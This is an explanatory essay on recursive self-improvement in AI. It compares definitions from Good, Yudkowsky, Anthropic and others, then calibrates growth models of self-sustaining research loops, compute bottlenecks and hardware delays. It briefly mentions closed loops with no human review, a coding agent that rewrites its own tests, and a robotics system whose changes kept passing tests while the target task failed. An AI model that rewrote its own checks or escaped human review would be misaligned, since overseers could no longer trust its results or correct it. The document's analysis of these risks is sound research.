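# Recursive self-improvement through AI coding and data automation, and how far it reaches into hardware and physical research

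## What counts as recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system helps to produce a better AI system, which in turn helps to produce a better one still. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes it simply as one AI designing and creating a better AI, which then does the same. The idea dates from the 1960s but had no practical use until 2025 and 2026, when language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can now write and run software) took over much of the programming at some of the companies that build them.

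The phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) spread on social media after Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, which described this change within the company. People have since used it for anything from a coding assistant to a system that builds its successor without human help. OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of RSI in today's systems, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *RSI Is the New AGI*. Anthropic wrote that RSI had not arrived. The two companies seem to disagree more about what the term means than about the facts.

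### How developers build a model

AI R&D, the research and engineering behind a new model, has roughly seven steps. A team chooses a question, such as whether more mathematics in the training data would make a model reason better. It collects data and cleans it by removing duplicates and corrupted files, correcting labels and deciding how much of each kind to keep. Engineers write the code. The team runs experiments, mostly on small models because large ones cost so much, and then judges whether the gain is real and will hold at full size. Changes that pass go into the final training run, which adjusts the billions of numerical settings, or weights, inside the model. The company then deploys the model to paying users, and the team returns to the first step with their complaints.

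All this depends on chips, electricity, buildings and money. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its R&D computing power for final training runs and 90% for experiments. An AI that writes the code for an experiment in a minute instead of a day may therefore just lengthen the queue for chips.

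Anthropic divides the human work into engineering (code, infrastructure, monitoring training) and research (which experiments to run, what the results mean, what to try next). Anthropic reports that Claude can find its own method for a vaguely described engineering problem, and can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment. Large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals.

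### Machines that redesign themselves

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

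The definition implies better machines, but the explosion requires a further premise, which the philosopher David Chalmers later named the proportionality thesis. As quoted in the economist Tom Cunningham's collection *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the thesis is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each improvement raises the difficulty of the next by more than it raises the machines' ability to design, the machines keep improving, but more and more slowly.

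Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, popularised the term RSI and plausibly coined it. His post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) predicts that a process good at developing other processes, when applied to itself, should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for runaway growth. He considered progress at anything like a human pace extremely unlikely. AI progress since then has neither flatlined nor run away, but this hardly refutes him, because people have been part of the process throughout.

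In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky recast Good's paragraph as a question about returns on investment, asking how much more cognitive work a mind gets back when it invests cognitive work in making better minds. In the passage, quoted in Cunningham's collection, that investment can take the form of "more computing power, faster computers, or improved cognitive algorithms". The idea therefore included hardware well before language models could write code.

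### How much autonomy, and what has to get better

Recent authors differ in two places: how much a person may still do, and what exactly must improve.

Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, which excludes current practice, in which people pick the problems. Its essay is not quite consistent, since it also refers to "full" recursive self-improvement, which implies a partial kind. Der Spiegel (2026) reports much the same standard from an interviewee, Yang, who says a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would break that goal into smaller tasks itself. Because people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and still check the results, Yang does not regard current practice as genuine RSI.

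*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that an AI system "participates in modifying itself", keeps the changes, and uses the revised system from then on. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses a broader definition. It distinguishes improvement through code and designs, including chip designs, from improvement through data that one generation of AI leaves for the next, and adds gains from division of labour among many AI agents. The report says weak loops that include people are arguably already at play; its examples include automated search for network architectures and AI-assisted hardware design. A preprint described in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* grades systems on five levels, with people leading most of the work at the lower ones.

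The other dispute concerns the improver, the procedure that proposes and makes the changes. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 classification, which has three levels. The first is self-modification without improvement, as when a computer virus rewrites its own code to escape detection. The second, "weak" RSI, improves performance inside a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. The third, "strong" RSI, improves the capacity to improve, and no deployed system has convincingly reached it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) formalizes the strict view, requiring the system to revise the mechanism that will make its later revisions and then use the revised mechanism. Most research systems fall short of that. According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), they make the products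 of research, such as model training, more efficient while the research process stays fixed.

Anthropic's definition depends on who does the work, and Yampolskiy's on whether the improver has improved. A definition can be strict on one of these points without being strict on the other. For example, a laboratory full of people could meet Yampolskiy's definition if their AI tools kept making the whole laboratory better at research.

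The improver is also much harder to test than the product. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) describe a swap test that would settle whether the improver has got better. It gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and budget, then compares what each produces. They read 114 studies in full. Of these, 26 claimed a better improver and 23 of the 26 reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared an earlier improver with a later one from identical starting points at a matched budget. A rising benchmark score is no substitute for this test, since it may only reflect a longer search. In one robotics study they cite, changes to the robot's skills kept passing their tests while the robot never succeeded at the target task.

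### Four claims about speed

Cunningham and colleagues found the existing uses of "RSI" so inconsistent that they mostly replaced the term with four others.

A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs become its later inputs. Most technologies have feedback loops (better machine tools help make better machine tools), and AI has had them for a long time. R&D automatability means that AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI can speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. An intelligence explosion, in this usage, means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

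Each of these can happen without leading to the next, though Good more or less assumed that it would. A feedback loop, for example, need not make researchers replaceable. A spreadsheet helps the people who design the next computer, but nobody expects it to replace them.

Research can become automatable without speeding up. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million a year on researchers, and AI reaches exactly the standard in the definition. The laboratory can replace the researchers with AI, spend the same $100 million and get the same discoveries at the same rate. For progress to speed up, AI labour has to get better or cheaper faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find, and the supply of chips for experiments must not limit progress. The exact condition is that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency, meaning less computation for the same capability, must raise the rate of further improvement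 by more than 1%. Regulation or slow adoption could also keep people in jobs that AI could do.

Acceleration does not have to end in an explosion either. Suppose capability grows by 10% in one year, 20% in the next, then 40%, with the growth rate doubling every year. This is faster than growth at any constant rate, but capability is still finite on every date. An explosion requires faster acceleration. For example, if capability doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, and so on, it doubles infinitely many times within two years. In practice, acceleration may also stop. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If these already reach 50% of the possible efficiency, more intelligence can at most double it. They expect "growth spurts" of this kind because AI will help with some parts of training a model more than with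 others.

Acceleration also does not imply that AI can improve itself without people. It requires only that human labour stay fixed, and a process with a fixed staff of a thousand may still depend on their judgement.

### What the loop changes, and who checks it

Cunningham and colleagues classify loops by their outcome, while *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) classifies them by how they are built. It sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 along two axes.

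One way to classify the papers is by what the system improves. In 393 papers, it improves its behaviour in use, for example when a model critiques and rewrites its own answer or an agent edits its own prompts and tools. In 340, it improves the model's weights through training on data or rewards that it generated itself. Another 318 papers cover improvements to the evaluator, which is the test or judge used to measure improvement, and 139 cover improvements to the research process as a whole. The remaining 60 deal with theory, limits and safety.

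The other axis is who validates the improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human "on" the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite selects the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its changes with no human review.

Nearly all of the papers belong to the middle group, in which a person audits an automatic signal. Chen, Wang and Qu regard most of this work as bounded self-refinement, meaning improvement against a fixed, external evaluator. A coding agent that works until its program passes a given set of tests is bounded, but one that also rewrites the tests has started to move towards open-ended RSI, where nothing outside the loop fixes what counts as progress. A closed loop can still be small in scope. A program that tunes one setting overnight and installs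 the result may have no reviewer, but it is far from Anthropic's idea of an AI that builds its successor.

How easily results can be checked seems to determine where self-improvement loops appear. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.75 between how many of these loops researchers have closed in a field and how hard that field's results are to check. Code and mathematics have verifiers, programs that check whether an output is correct, but there is no verifier for choosing a worthwhile research question.

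Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge gaps in the grid. Both axes take the objective as given, so the grid does not distinguish a system that efficiently pursues an outdated target from one that pursues the right target. It also cannot record that a single system first improved its answers, then its evaluator, then its research method. It has no column for hardware, which would have to go under research. The survey covers published work, but the most advanced loops probably run inside companies that publish little.

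### What is the "self"?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. Today's agents are many copies of one trained model, running at once on tasks that a program can grade, so the self could be the copy, the model, the software around it, or the company. He also argues that amplification needs varied input, and compares a sealed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, where the sound builds into noise. Something has to generate a fresh signal, and something has to change that signal when it stops being useful. In his view, models cannot yet produce signals of equal quality at every layer of their own construction.

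Recursive self-improvement can be defined without requiring a single AI that improves itself. Genewein and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "self" in a purely structural sense, with no philosophical implications. They mean that the process refers to itself, and it could as well be called "auto-improvement". *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the term to the entire system of AI R&D, which includes the models and everything needed to generate, evaluate, train and deploy their successors, and can include human researchers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also does not require one AI that rewrites itself, only that improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement.

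This answers the question about the word "self", but it reduces the claim to one about a feedback loop. Once the boundary includes the researchers, any company that improves its products with its own products has a "self" that improves, as did every computer manufacturer of the last seventy years. To make a stronger claim, a defender has to say which parts of the work inside the boundary people still do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does require authors to specify the degree and location of human involvement. The redefinition doesn't answer Salvaggio's point about signals, which Chen, Wang and Qu, whom he quotes, concede when they write that every improvement loop "is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment".

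### One agent, three jobs

The definitions are easier to compare on a single case, such as an AI agent cleaning data. The agent is a language model that can open files, run programs and act on what it finds. It removes duplicates, repairs formats and flags labels that look wrong. A person assigns the job and checks a sample of the output. The agent's code and weights don't change while it works.

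A geneticist uses an AI agent to clean DNA sequencing data. An AI company uses the same agent to clean the training data for its next model. A chip manufacturer uses it to clean measurements from test chips, and engineers find a design flaw in the cleaned data. Two product generations later, AI companies train their models on a better chip.

| Definition | Geneticist's data | Next model's training data | Measurements behind a better chip |
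|---|---|---|---|
| Good: a machine beyond any human designs better machines | No | No | No |
| Yudkowsky (2008): an improving process turned on itself | No | Only if the new model is better at making models | No |
| Anthropic: AI builds its successor with full autonomy | No | No | No |
| *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*: the revising mechanism revises itself | No | No, while the cleaning method stays fixed | No |
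| *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*: AI participates in modifying itself | No | Yes, if the new model then runs the agent | Doubtful |
| Genewein and colleagues: code, designs, data or cooperation feed later AI | Yes, on a literal reading | Yes, through data | Yes, through hardware |
| Cunningham and colleagues: feedback loop | Only through revenue | Yes | Yes, with a long delay |

Good's definition excludes a data-cleaning agent because the agent is not ultraintelligent. Anthropic's definition excludes it because cleaning is only one of seven steps and because a person assigned and checked the work. Neither exclusion depends on how well the agent does its job.

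The disputed case is training data. If an agent cleans the data and the next model is better as a result, the agent has contributed to a successor. That meets the participation definition once the new model takes over the cleaning. Under the stricter definitions, a better model alone is not enough. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) usefully frames the question as whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. A swap test could check this by giving the old and new agents the same raw data and budget, training a model on each cleaned dataset, and comparing the models' performance.

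Whether the chip case counts depends on how long a feedback loop can be and still qualify. Yudkowsky's 2013 definition would include it, since he counts faster computers as a form of reinvestment, but his 2008 definition seems not to. Chips take far longer than training data to feed back into AI improvement because a factory has to make them, and Genewein and colleagues expect such physical steps to dampen the whole process.

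The geneticist's data mostly don't count as recursive self-improvement. However, Genewein and colleagues count any data that someone can reuse to save later cognitive effort, which would include a clean public dataset, though they probably didn't intend a definition that wide. The economic route is a more serious case. The geneticist pays for the agent, and the AI company spends the money on chips to train its next model. Cunningham and colleagues include loops of this sort in their fuller model and consider it self-evident that they operate inside AI firms. If these loops count, nearly every paying customer takes part in one, and the definition can't separate AI research from ordinary business.

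Their other three terms apply to a whole research system, not a single job. They concern whether AI could replace researchers at equal cost, or whether progress accelerates with outside inputs fixed. In Chen, Wang and Qu's grid, the training-data job belongs with systems that improve a model through training with a person on the loop. The geneticist's job doesn't fit in the grid because the agent improves nothing of its own.

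Much of the disagreement over RSI comes from conflating three questions: how much of the work is automated, whether a person is still needed anywhere in it (to choose the goal, check the result or approve the electricity use), and whether progress is speeding up. Suppose the company with the data-cleaning agent reports that software now does 95% of its cleaning. That answers the first question for one step of seven. It doesn't show whether the remaining 5% is a formality or a judgement that everything else depends on. The company's models might also be improving at the same rate as before, because the saved hours are spent waiting for chips.

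## Growth models: when a research loop sustains itself

Suppose a project to improve an AI model takes 100 days. Coding and data work take up 40 of them. Waiting for experiments to finish, judging the results and getting approval for more chips take up the other 60. An AI system that does the coding and data work ten times faster cuts those 40 days to 4, so the project takes 64 days, a speed-up of 1.56 times. Even if the AI did it instantly, 60 days would remain, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1.67 times.

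That limit treats the 60 days as fixed, but better analysis can make some slow steps unnecessary. If the 60 days consist of six ten-day experiments, and the AI correctly predicts from earlier results that two will fail, the team can skip them. The project then takes 44 days, a speed-up of 2.27. The limit of 1.67 applies only to an AI that does the same steps faster. It is much harder to estimate how many slow steps a more capable system could eliminate, and much of the disagreement over growth models stems from this uncertainty.

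Progress keeps accelerating only if each completed project speeds up later ones. A one-off speed-up, even a large one, does not create this loop. After a gain of 1.56, the company completes projects at a new, constant rate.

### The core feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a condition that researchers can in principle measure. They start from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of ordinary research. Here, the model's central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, A, which rises as a given capability needs less computation. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so on that measure A rose 700-fold.

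Let D, for discovery, be the amount researchers add to A each year. A higher A can raise D, because earlier insights help with new ones, or lower it, because the easy ideas have gone. Economists express this effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in D when A rises by 1%. The growth rate of A is D divided by A, so it stays constant if a 1% rise in A also raises D by 1%. Growth slows if D rises by only 0.7%, and accelerates if D rises by 1.2%. The threshold between slowing and accelerating growth is therefore an elasticity of exactly one. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below one, so steady progress has taken more and more researchers.

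The next stage of the model adds AI capability, written C. Better algorithms produce a more capable AI from the same training compute, and a more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. This is the core feedback loop. To get its strength, multiply the elasticities along the way. If a 1% rise in A raises C by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in C raises D by 0.8%, the loop contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Adding the direct effect of A on D gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

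E(D,A) + E(C,A) × E(D,C) > 1

E(D,A) is the elasticity of D with respect to A, and the other E terms are defined the same way. With a direct effect of 0.4, the total in this invented example is 0.8, and growth slows unless the company keeps adding people or chips. If a 1% rise in C raised D by 1.4% instead, the total would be 1.1, and growth would accelerate with the same staff and chips.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up AI progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* simulates a loop that never amplifies its own gains but still brings an illustrative milestone for human-level AI forward from 24 years to about 21.

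### Fifteen per cent against nine

To put numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into one quantity, research effort. They then rearrange the condition into a product of three terms:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is estimated to have tripled each year. The number of staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips 3.3-fold, so research effort is assumed to have tripled each year too. The two growth rates are then equal, which makes the return to research 1.

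Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks. Across past models, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 has added roughly 6.5 ECI points. Cunningham's team assumes that better algorithms help as much as the equivalent amount of extra compute, so the last term is 6.5.

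They have almost no evidence for the middle term, so they solve for the value it would need, which is 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

Over a year, algorithmic efficiency triples, which adds about seven ECI points. If each point raises research productivity by about 15%, seven points roughly triple it. Companies previously had to triple their research effort each year, by hiring people and buying chips, to keep algorithmic efficiency tripling. At the 15% threshold, AI alone supplies that growth in research effort.

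A rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies from that time did not show conclusively that AI made engineers any faster. More recently, engineers whom Anthropic surveyed for its report on Claude Mythos Preview estimated that they were about four times as productive with AI as without it. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. At that rate, seven ECI points raise research effort by a factor of about 1.9 instead of 3, so progress would slow if the company stopped adding people and chips.

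### How the result moves

The fourfold uplift is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, surveyed technical workers more broadly and got figures between 1.4 and 2. Anthropic reports that its engineers now merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa argues in a post listed among METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure implies that coding agents alone give individual Anthropic researchers an uplift above two.

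| Uplift gained over 16 ECI points | Where the figure comes from | Gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 to 2 | METR's survey of technical workers | 2% to 4% |
| 4 | Anthropic engineers' own estimate | 9% |
| 8 | Anthropic's code output, taken at face value | 13% |
| About 11 | Needed to reach the threshold | 15% |

Even the eightfold figure falls short of the threshold, but every row is an average over the whole period, which can hide a higher recent return. If uplift rose slowly to 2 over the first twelve ECI points and then doubled to 4 over the last four, the average would still be 9% per point, but the recent gain would be 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The return on the newest models matters most for a forecast, but nobody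 has published an estimate of it.

A different correction lowers the figure, because uplift measures how much faster people work, and people are only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If AI speeds up only that third, the 9% falls to about 3%.

The threshold is also uncertain. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold progress a year across the whole process of building a model. With research effort still tripling, that would double the return to research and lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal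 coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithmic efficiency is not, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

The same paper offers a second way to estimate the middle term, based on how many extra copies of a model would be worth as much as one more ECI point. Older data suggest 15% to 30% more copies. Multiplying that percentage by the share of R&D spending that goes to running AI researchers gives the gain per point. No company publishes this share, but it would have to be at least half for the gain to reach 15% per point.

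In a note accompanying the paper, Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say the most uncertain link is the effect of capability on algorithmic progress, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their reading of the numbers seems right to me, though most of the corrections to the 9% lower it.

### When one part improves and the rest does not

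Elasticities can fall as a loop runs. Suppose training a model involves two processes, both necessary, whose compute costs add up. Cunningham and colleagues write the overall efficiency A as

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

where AI can improve A2 but not A1. If both start at 1, A is 0.50. If AI then makes the second process 100 times as efficient, A rises only to 0.99, and no further improvement in A2 can lift it above 1. At the start, a 1% gain in A2 raises A by 0.5%. At the end it raises A by 0.01%. That elasticity is one of the factors in the product for the loop, so the loop stalls even though the AI is as good at improving A2 as ever.

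The 100-day project follows the same arithmetic, with days in place of compute. Again, it can escape the limit only if the AI starts improving A1. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help less with designing new model architectures, where results are expensive to check, than with making a model run faster on given chips. The part that doesn't improve could equally be the supply of good data.

Growth models can also separate narrow capability, which is skill at improving algorithms, from broad capability, which is skill at the many other tasks people pay for. The core loop needs only narrow capability, and in the simple version of the model, broad capability doesn't feed back into it. An AI company's training methods could therefore improve faster and faster while its models got better at office work at the same pace as before.

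Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much of each algorithmic gain reaches it and how that share changes. Suppose the loop for algorithmic efficiency adds up to 1.2. Algorithms then accelerate, because the total is above one. If every 1% rise in A also reduces the elasticity of broad capability by 0.3%, the total for broad capability is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is too low for it to accelerate.

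This matters for the calibration because the ECI combines many benchmarks and does not measure research skill. A model could gain an ECI point from better answers in chemistry without becoming more useful to the people who train models. Conversely, Cunningham and colleagues point out that a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, and that this one discovery could make later models better at nearly everything.

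### Can researchers replace chips?

The dispute over compute is about whether more or better research labour can make up for a fixed supply of experiment compute. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution between the two. If it is below one, labour and compute are complements, and plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. If it is above one, they are substitutes.

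If AI multiplies research labour by 100 in a laboratory where labour and compute matter equally, and compute stays the same, the gain in research effort depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort doubles, and no amount of extra labour would take it past that. With an elasticity of 1 it rises tenfold, and with an elasticity of 2 about thirtyfold.

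Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this number. They assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of an economic production function to them. The method looks at how companies respond to changes in relative prices. When chips become cheaper relative to researchers, the two are probably substitutes if companies shift their spending strongly towards chips, and probably complements if companies keep buying both in similar proportions.

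Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They cite the quality of the data and uncertainty about whether researchers need more experiment compute as final training runs get larger. If trial runs must grow with final runs, a fixed stock of chips allows fewer and fewer useful trials. The growth models also depend on what would happen if a company had a hundred times its usual research labour per chip. Better company accounts couldn't show this, because none of the companies in the data has been in that situation.

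The case for substitution is that good researchers waste fewer experiments by choosing better ones, stopping failures early and learning more from small runs. But small runs can be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones, which suggests that many of the gains need big training runs.

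They illustrate the extreme version with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute at 10, raising efficiency from 1 to 10 lifts capability from 10 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing unless training compute also grows. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their companies kept buying more chips. If the supply of chips were fixed, they would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

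A company could settle much of this with an experiment that gives teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compares their progress. Cunningham and colleagues admit that this is expensive and suggest using AI labour in place of people. Their cheapest proposal is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Loops through chips and money

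The analysis so far has assumed a fixed supply of chips. In 2025, the research organisation Forethought divided the possible feedback into three loops. In the software loop, which is the core loop above, AI improves algorithms. In the chip-technology loop, AI helps design better chips, which later AI systems run on. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots help build more chips and the factories that make them.

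In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, better or more plentiful chips raise training compute, experiment compute and the compute available for running AI researchers, which are the inputs that limit a software loop. An AI that designs a chip with twice the performance therefore also raises the limit on how many algorithmic ideas a laboratory can test.

The economic loop, in which money from customers and investors buys chips for the next model, does not require AI to contribute to chip design. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues argue in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that, across the whole economy, abundant AI labour could speed up technology outside AI as well as the production of goods and services.

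The strengths of these loops add up. On the calibration above, the core loop has a strength of about 0.56, which is the 9% multiplied by 6.5. The other loops would have to supply the remaining 0.44 to bring the total to 1. Cunningham and colleagues have yet to calibrate the fuller condition, but their formula allows a rough estimate. If extra money bought only training compute, the budget would have to grow by about 7% for each ECI point. If it also bought chips for experiments, the required growth would be lower.

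A 7% rise in budget per point seems small for a company whose revenue triples every year, but revenue also grows because more customers hear about the product. AI companies also still get much of their money from investors, who pay for expected capability and can change their minds. The link between capability and spending is weaker still for the economy as a whole. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

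### What a long delay does

The condition determines whether a loop grows but not how fast, and this distinction matters a great deal for hardware. To account for speed, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds the delay between an improvement in capability and the better research it leads to.

The paper defines a reproduction number R, analogous to the one epidemiologists use for infections. It is the gain a small improvement passes on, multiplied by the fraction of it that survives evaluation, training and deployment, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When R is 2, each extra unit of capability leads to two extra units after one trip round the loop. When R is below 1, the gain shrinks with every trip.

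If the delay is τ years, the extra gain can't grow faster than ln(R)/τ a year. More staff and money bring the growth rate closer to this limit but never above it. At R = 2, the extra gain doubles once per trip, so it can't double in less time than a trip takes. The table gives the shortest possible doubling time for the extra gain.

| Reproduction number R | Delay of 6 months | Delay of 2 years | Delay of 4 years |
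|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.9 years | 7.6 years | 15 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 2 years | 4 years |
| 4 | 3 months | 1 year | 2 years |

A software loop that barely amplifies itself, with a six-month delay, grows faster than a chip loop that doubles every gain but takes four years per cycle. These delays are assumptions, and the actual time needed to build a factory or connect a power supply has to come from records.

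Adding a hardware loop can also make a weak software loop self-sustaining without making it fast. Suppose each gain leads to a further gain 56% as large through software after six months, and another 60% as large through hardware after four years. Together these exceed 100%, so the process sustains itself. But the extra gain doubles only about once a decade, because the software gains shrink with each round and the hardware gains that make up the shortfall take four years to arrive. If both took six months, the extra gain would double in a little over two years.

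Delay also rules out the most extreme outcome, in which capability becomes infinite at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), also from Forethought, compares two versions of an equation in which capability starts at 1 and grows in proportion to its square. If the feedback is continuous, capability reaches infinity after one year. If each cycle of the loop takes a year, capability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806. That is much faster than exponential growth, but capability stays finite at every date. It could become infinite only if the cycles shortened so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and no factory, and probably no training run, can shorten its cycles that much.

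Hardware can also hold back a fast software loop. In one set of simulations, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI, and that available compute grows by about a quarter each year. If companies have eight times the compute that human-level AI needs when software first reaches that level, a shortage never delays progress. If they have twice as much as it needs, the shortage begins after human-level AI but before superintelligence. If they have only three quarters, both arrive late. These numbers are invented, but they show why the stock of spare chips when software reaches the human level could matter more than how fast companies add to it.

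Calibrating a growth model to a single company can miss growth that depends on gains spreading between companies. Suppose each of two laboratories passes on 70% of every gain to its own later research and 40% to the other's. Each laboratory alone has a reproduction number of 0.7, well below the threshold of 1, but the two together have a reproduction number of 1.1, so gains that circulate between them grow.

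### How far below the threshold?

The writer and futurist Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He points to OpenAI data showing that the company's models can reliably finish only short research tasks without help. He still expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies.

His gap is far wider than the one between 9% and 15%, which is a factor of less than two, but the model can produce it under different assumptions. Correcting for labour's share of costs cuts the 9% to about 3%, which leaves the loop about five times too weak. Also replacing the engineers' fourfold uplift with a twofold one leaves it about ten times too weak. Neither assumption is unreasonable. But the labour correction assumes that AI makes people faster and saves no experiments, which is also the assumption behind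 the limit of 1.67 in the 100-day project. And if algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the same corrections leave the loop only 2.5 to 5 times too weak.

So Naam's estimate is a defensible reading of the pessimistic inputs, but it describes the present. It is little help in predicting how long the gap will last, because the strength of the loop changes with each generation of models. The observed speed of progress doesn't settle whether the loop can sustain itself either. *Iron Makes Iron* quotes a November 2026 finding by METR that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. But the company's compute was growing too, and the condition for a self-sustaining loop is about what would happen if compute stayed fixed.

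Naam's follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that running more agents in parallel gets many problems solved sooner but quickly stops helping with harder ones. This matters for a loop in the model that the calibration leaves out. AI can also reduce the computing power it needs to run, which gives a laboratory more AI researchers for the same chips. In principle, that extra loop could push a weak core loop over the threshold, but it contributes little if additional agents add little. Cunningham and colleagues also lean toward the view that they add little, because agents that tried to speed up the training of a small model stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars of spending. A limit on the number of useful copies is little evidence about the value of a more capable agent.

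The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar view from spending data. According to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they find that AI progress has accelerated but each step has cost more than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In the model, harder-to-find ideas lower the direct effect of A on D, so the core loop has to make up more.

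Lambert (2026) argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that recursive self-improvement rests on three assumptions: the loop is closed, each round brings a bigger gain than the last, and no friction builds up. He expects friction to break all three, though he does not estimate the strength of the loop. Agents are good at lowering a single error score, but a useful model has to do well on many measures at once, and a change that helps one often harms another. He says that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

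Most of this fits the model well. The difficulty of combining many improvements is the problem of A1 and A2, and the complexity brake is a low elasticity of D with respect to A. But losses alone don't stop a loop. If each gain would have tripled on the way to the next model but half of it is lost, R is still 1.5. Lambert's conclusion holds only if the losses grow until R falls below one. He gives good reasons to expect them to grow but doesn't measure how fast. The condition also doesn't depend on his first assumption, since it allows for a fixed human staff.

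Lambert predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect, but whether it does depends on the scale. The calibration defines capability as the exponential of the ECI, so a series of AI models that gains the same number of ECI points every year grows exponentially in the growth model and linearly on Epoch's chart. A straight line on that chart would fit both Lambert's prediction and a loop exactly at the threshold.

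## Experiments on AI doing coding and AI research

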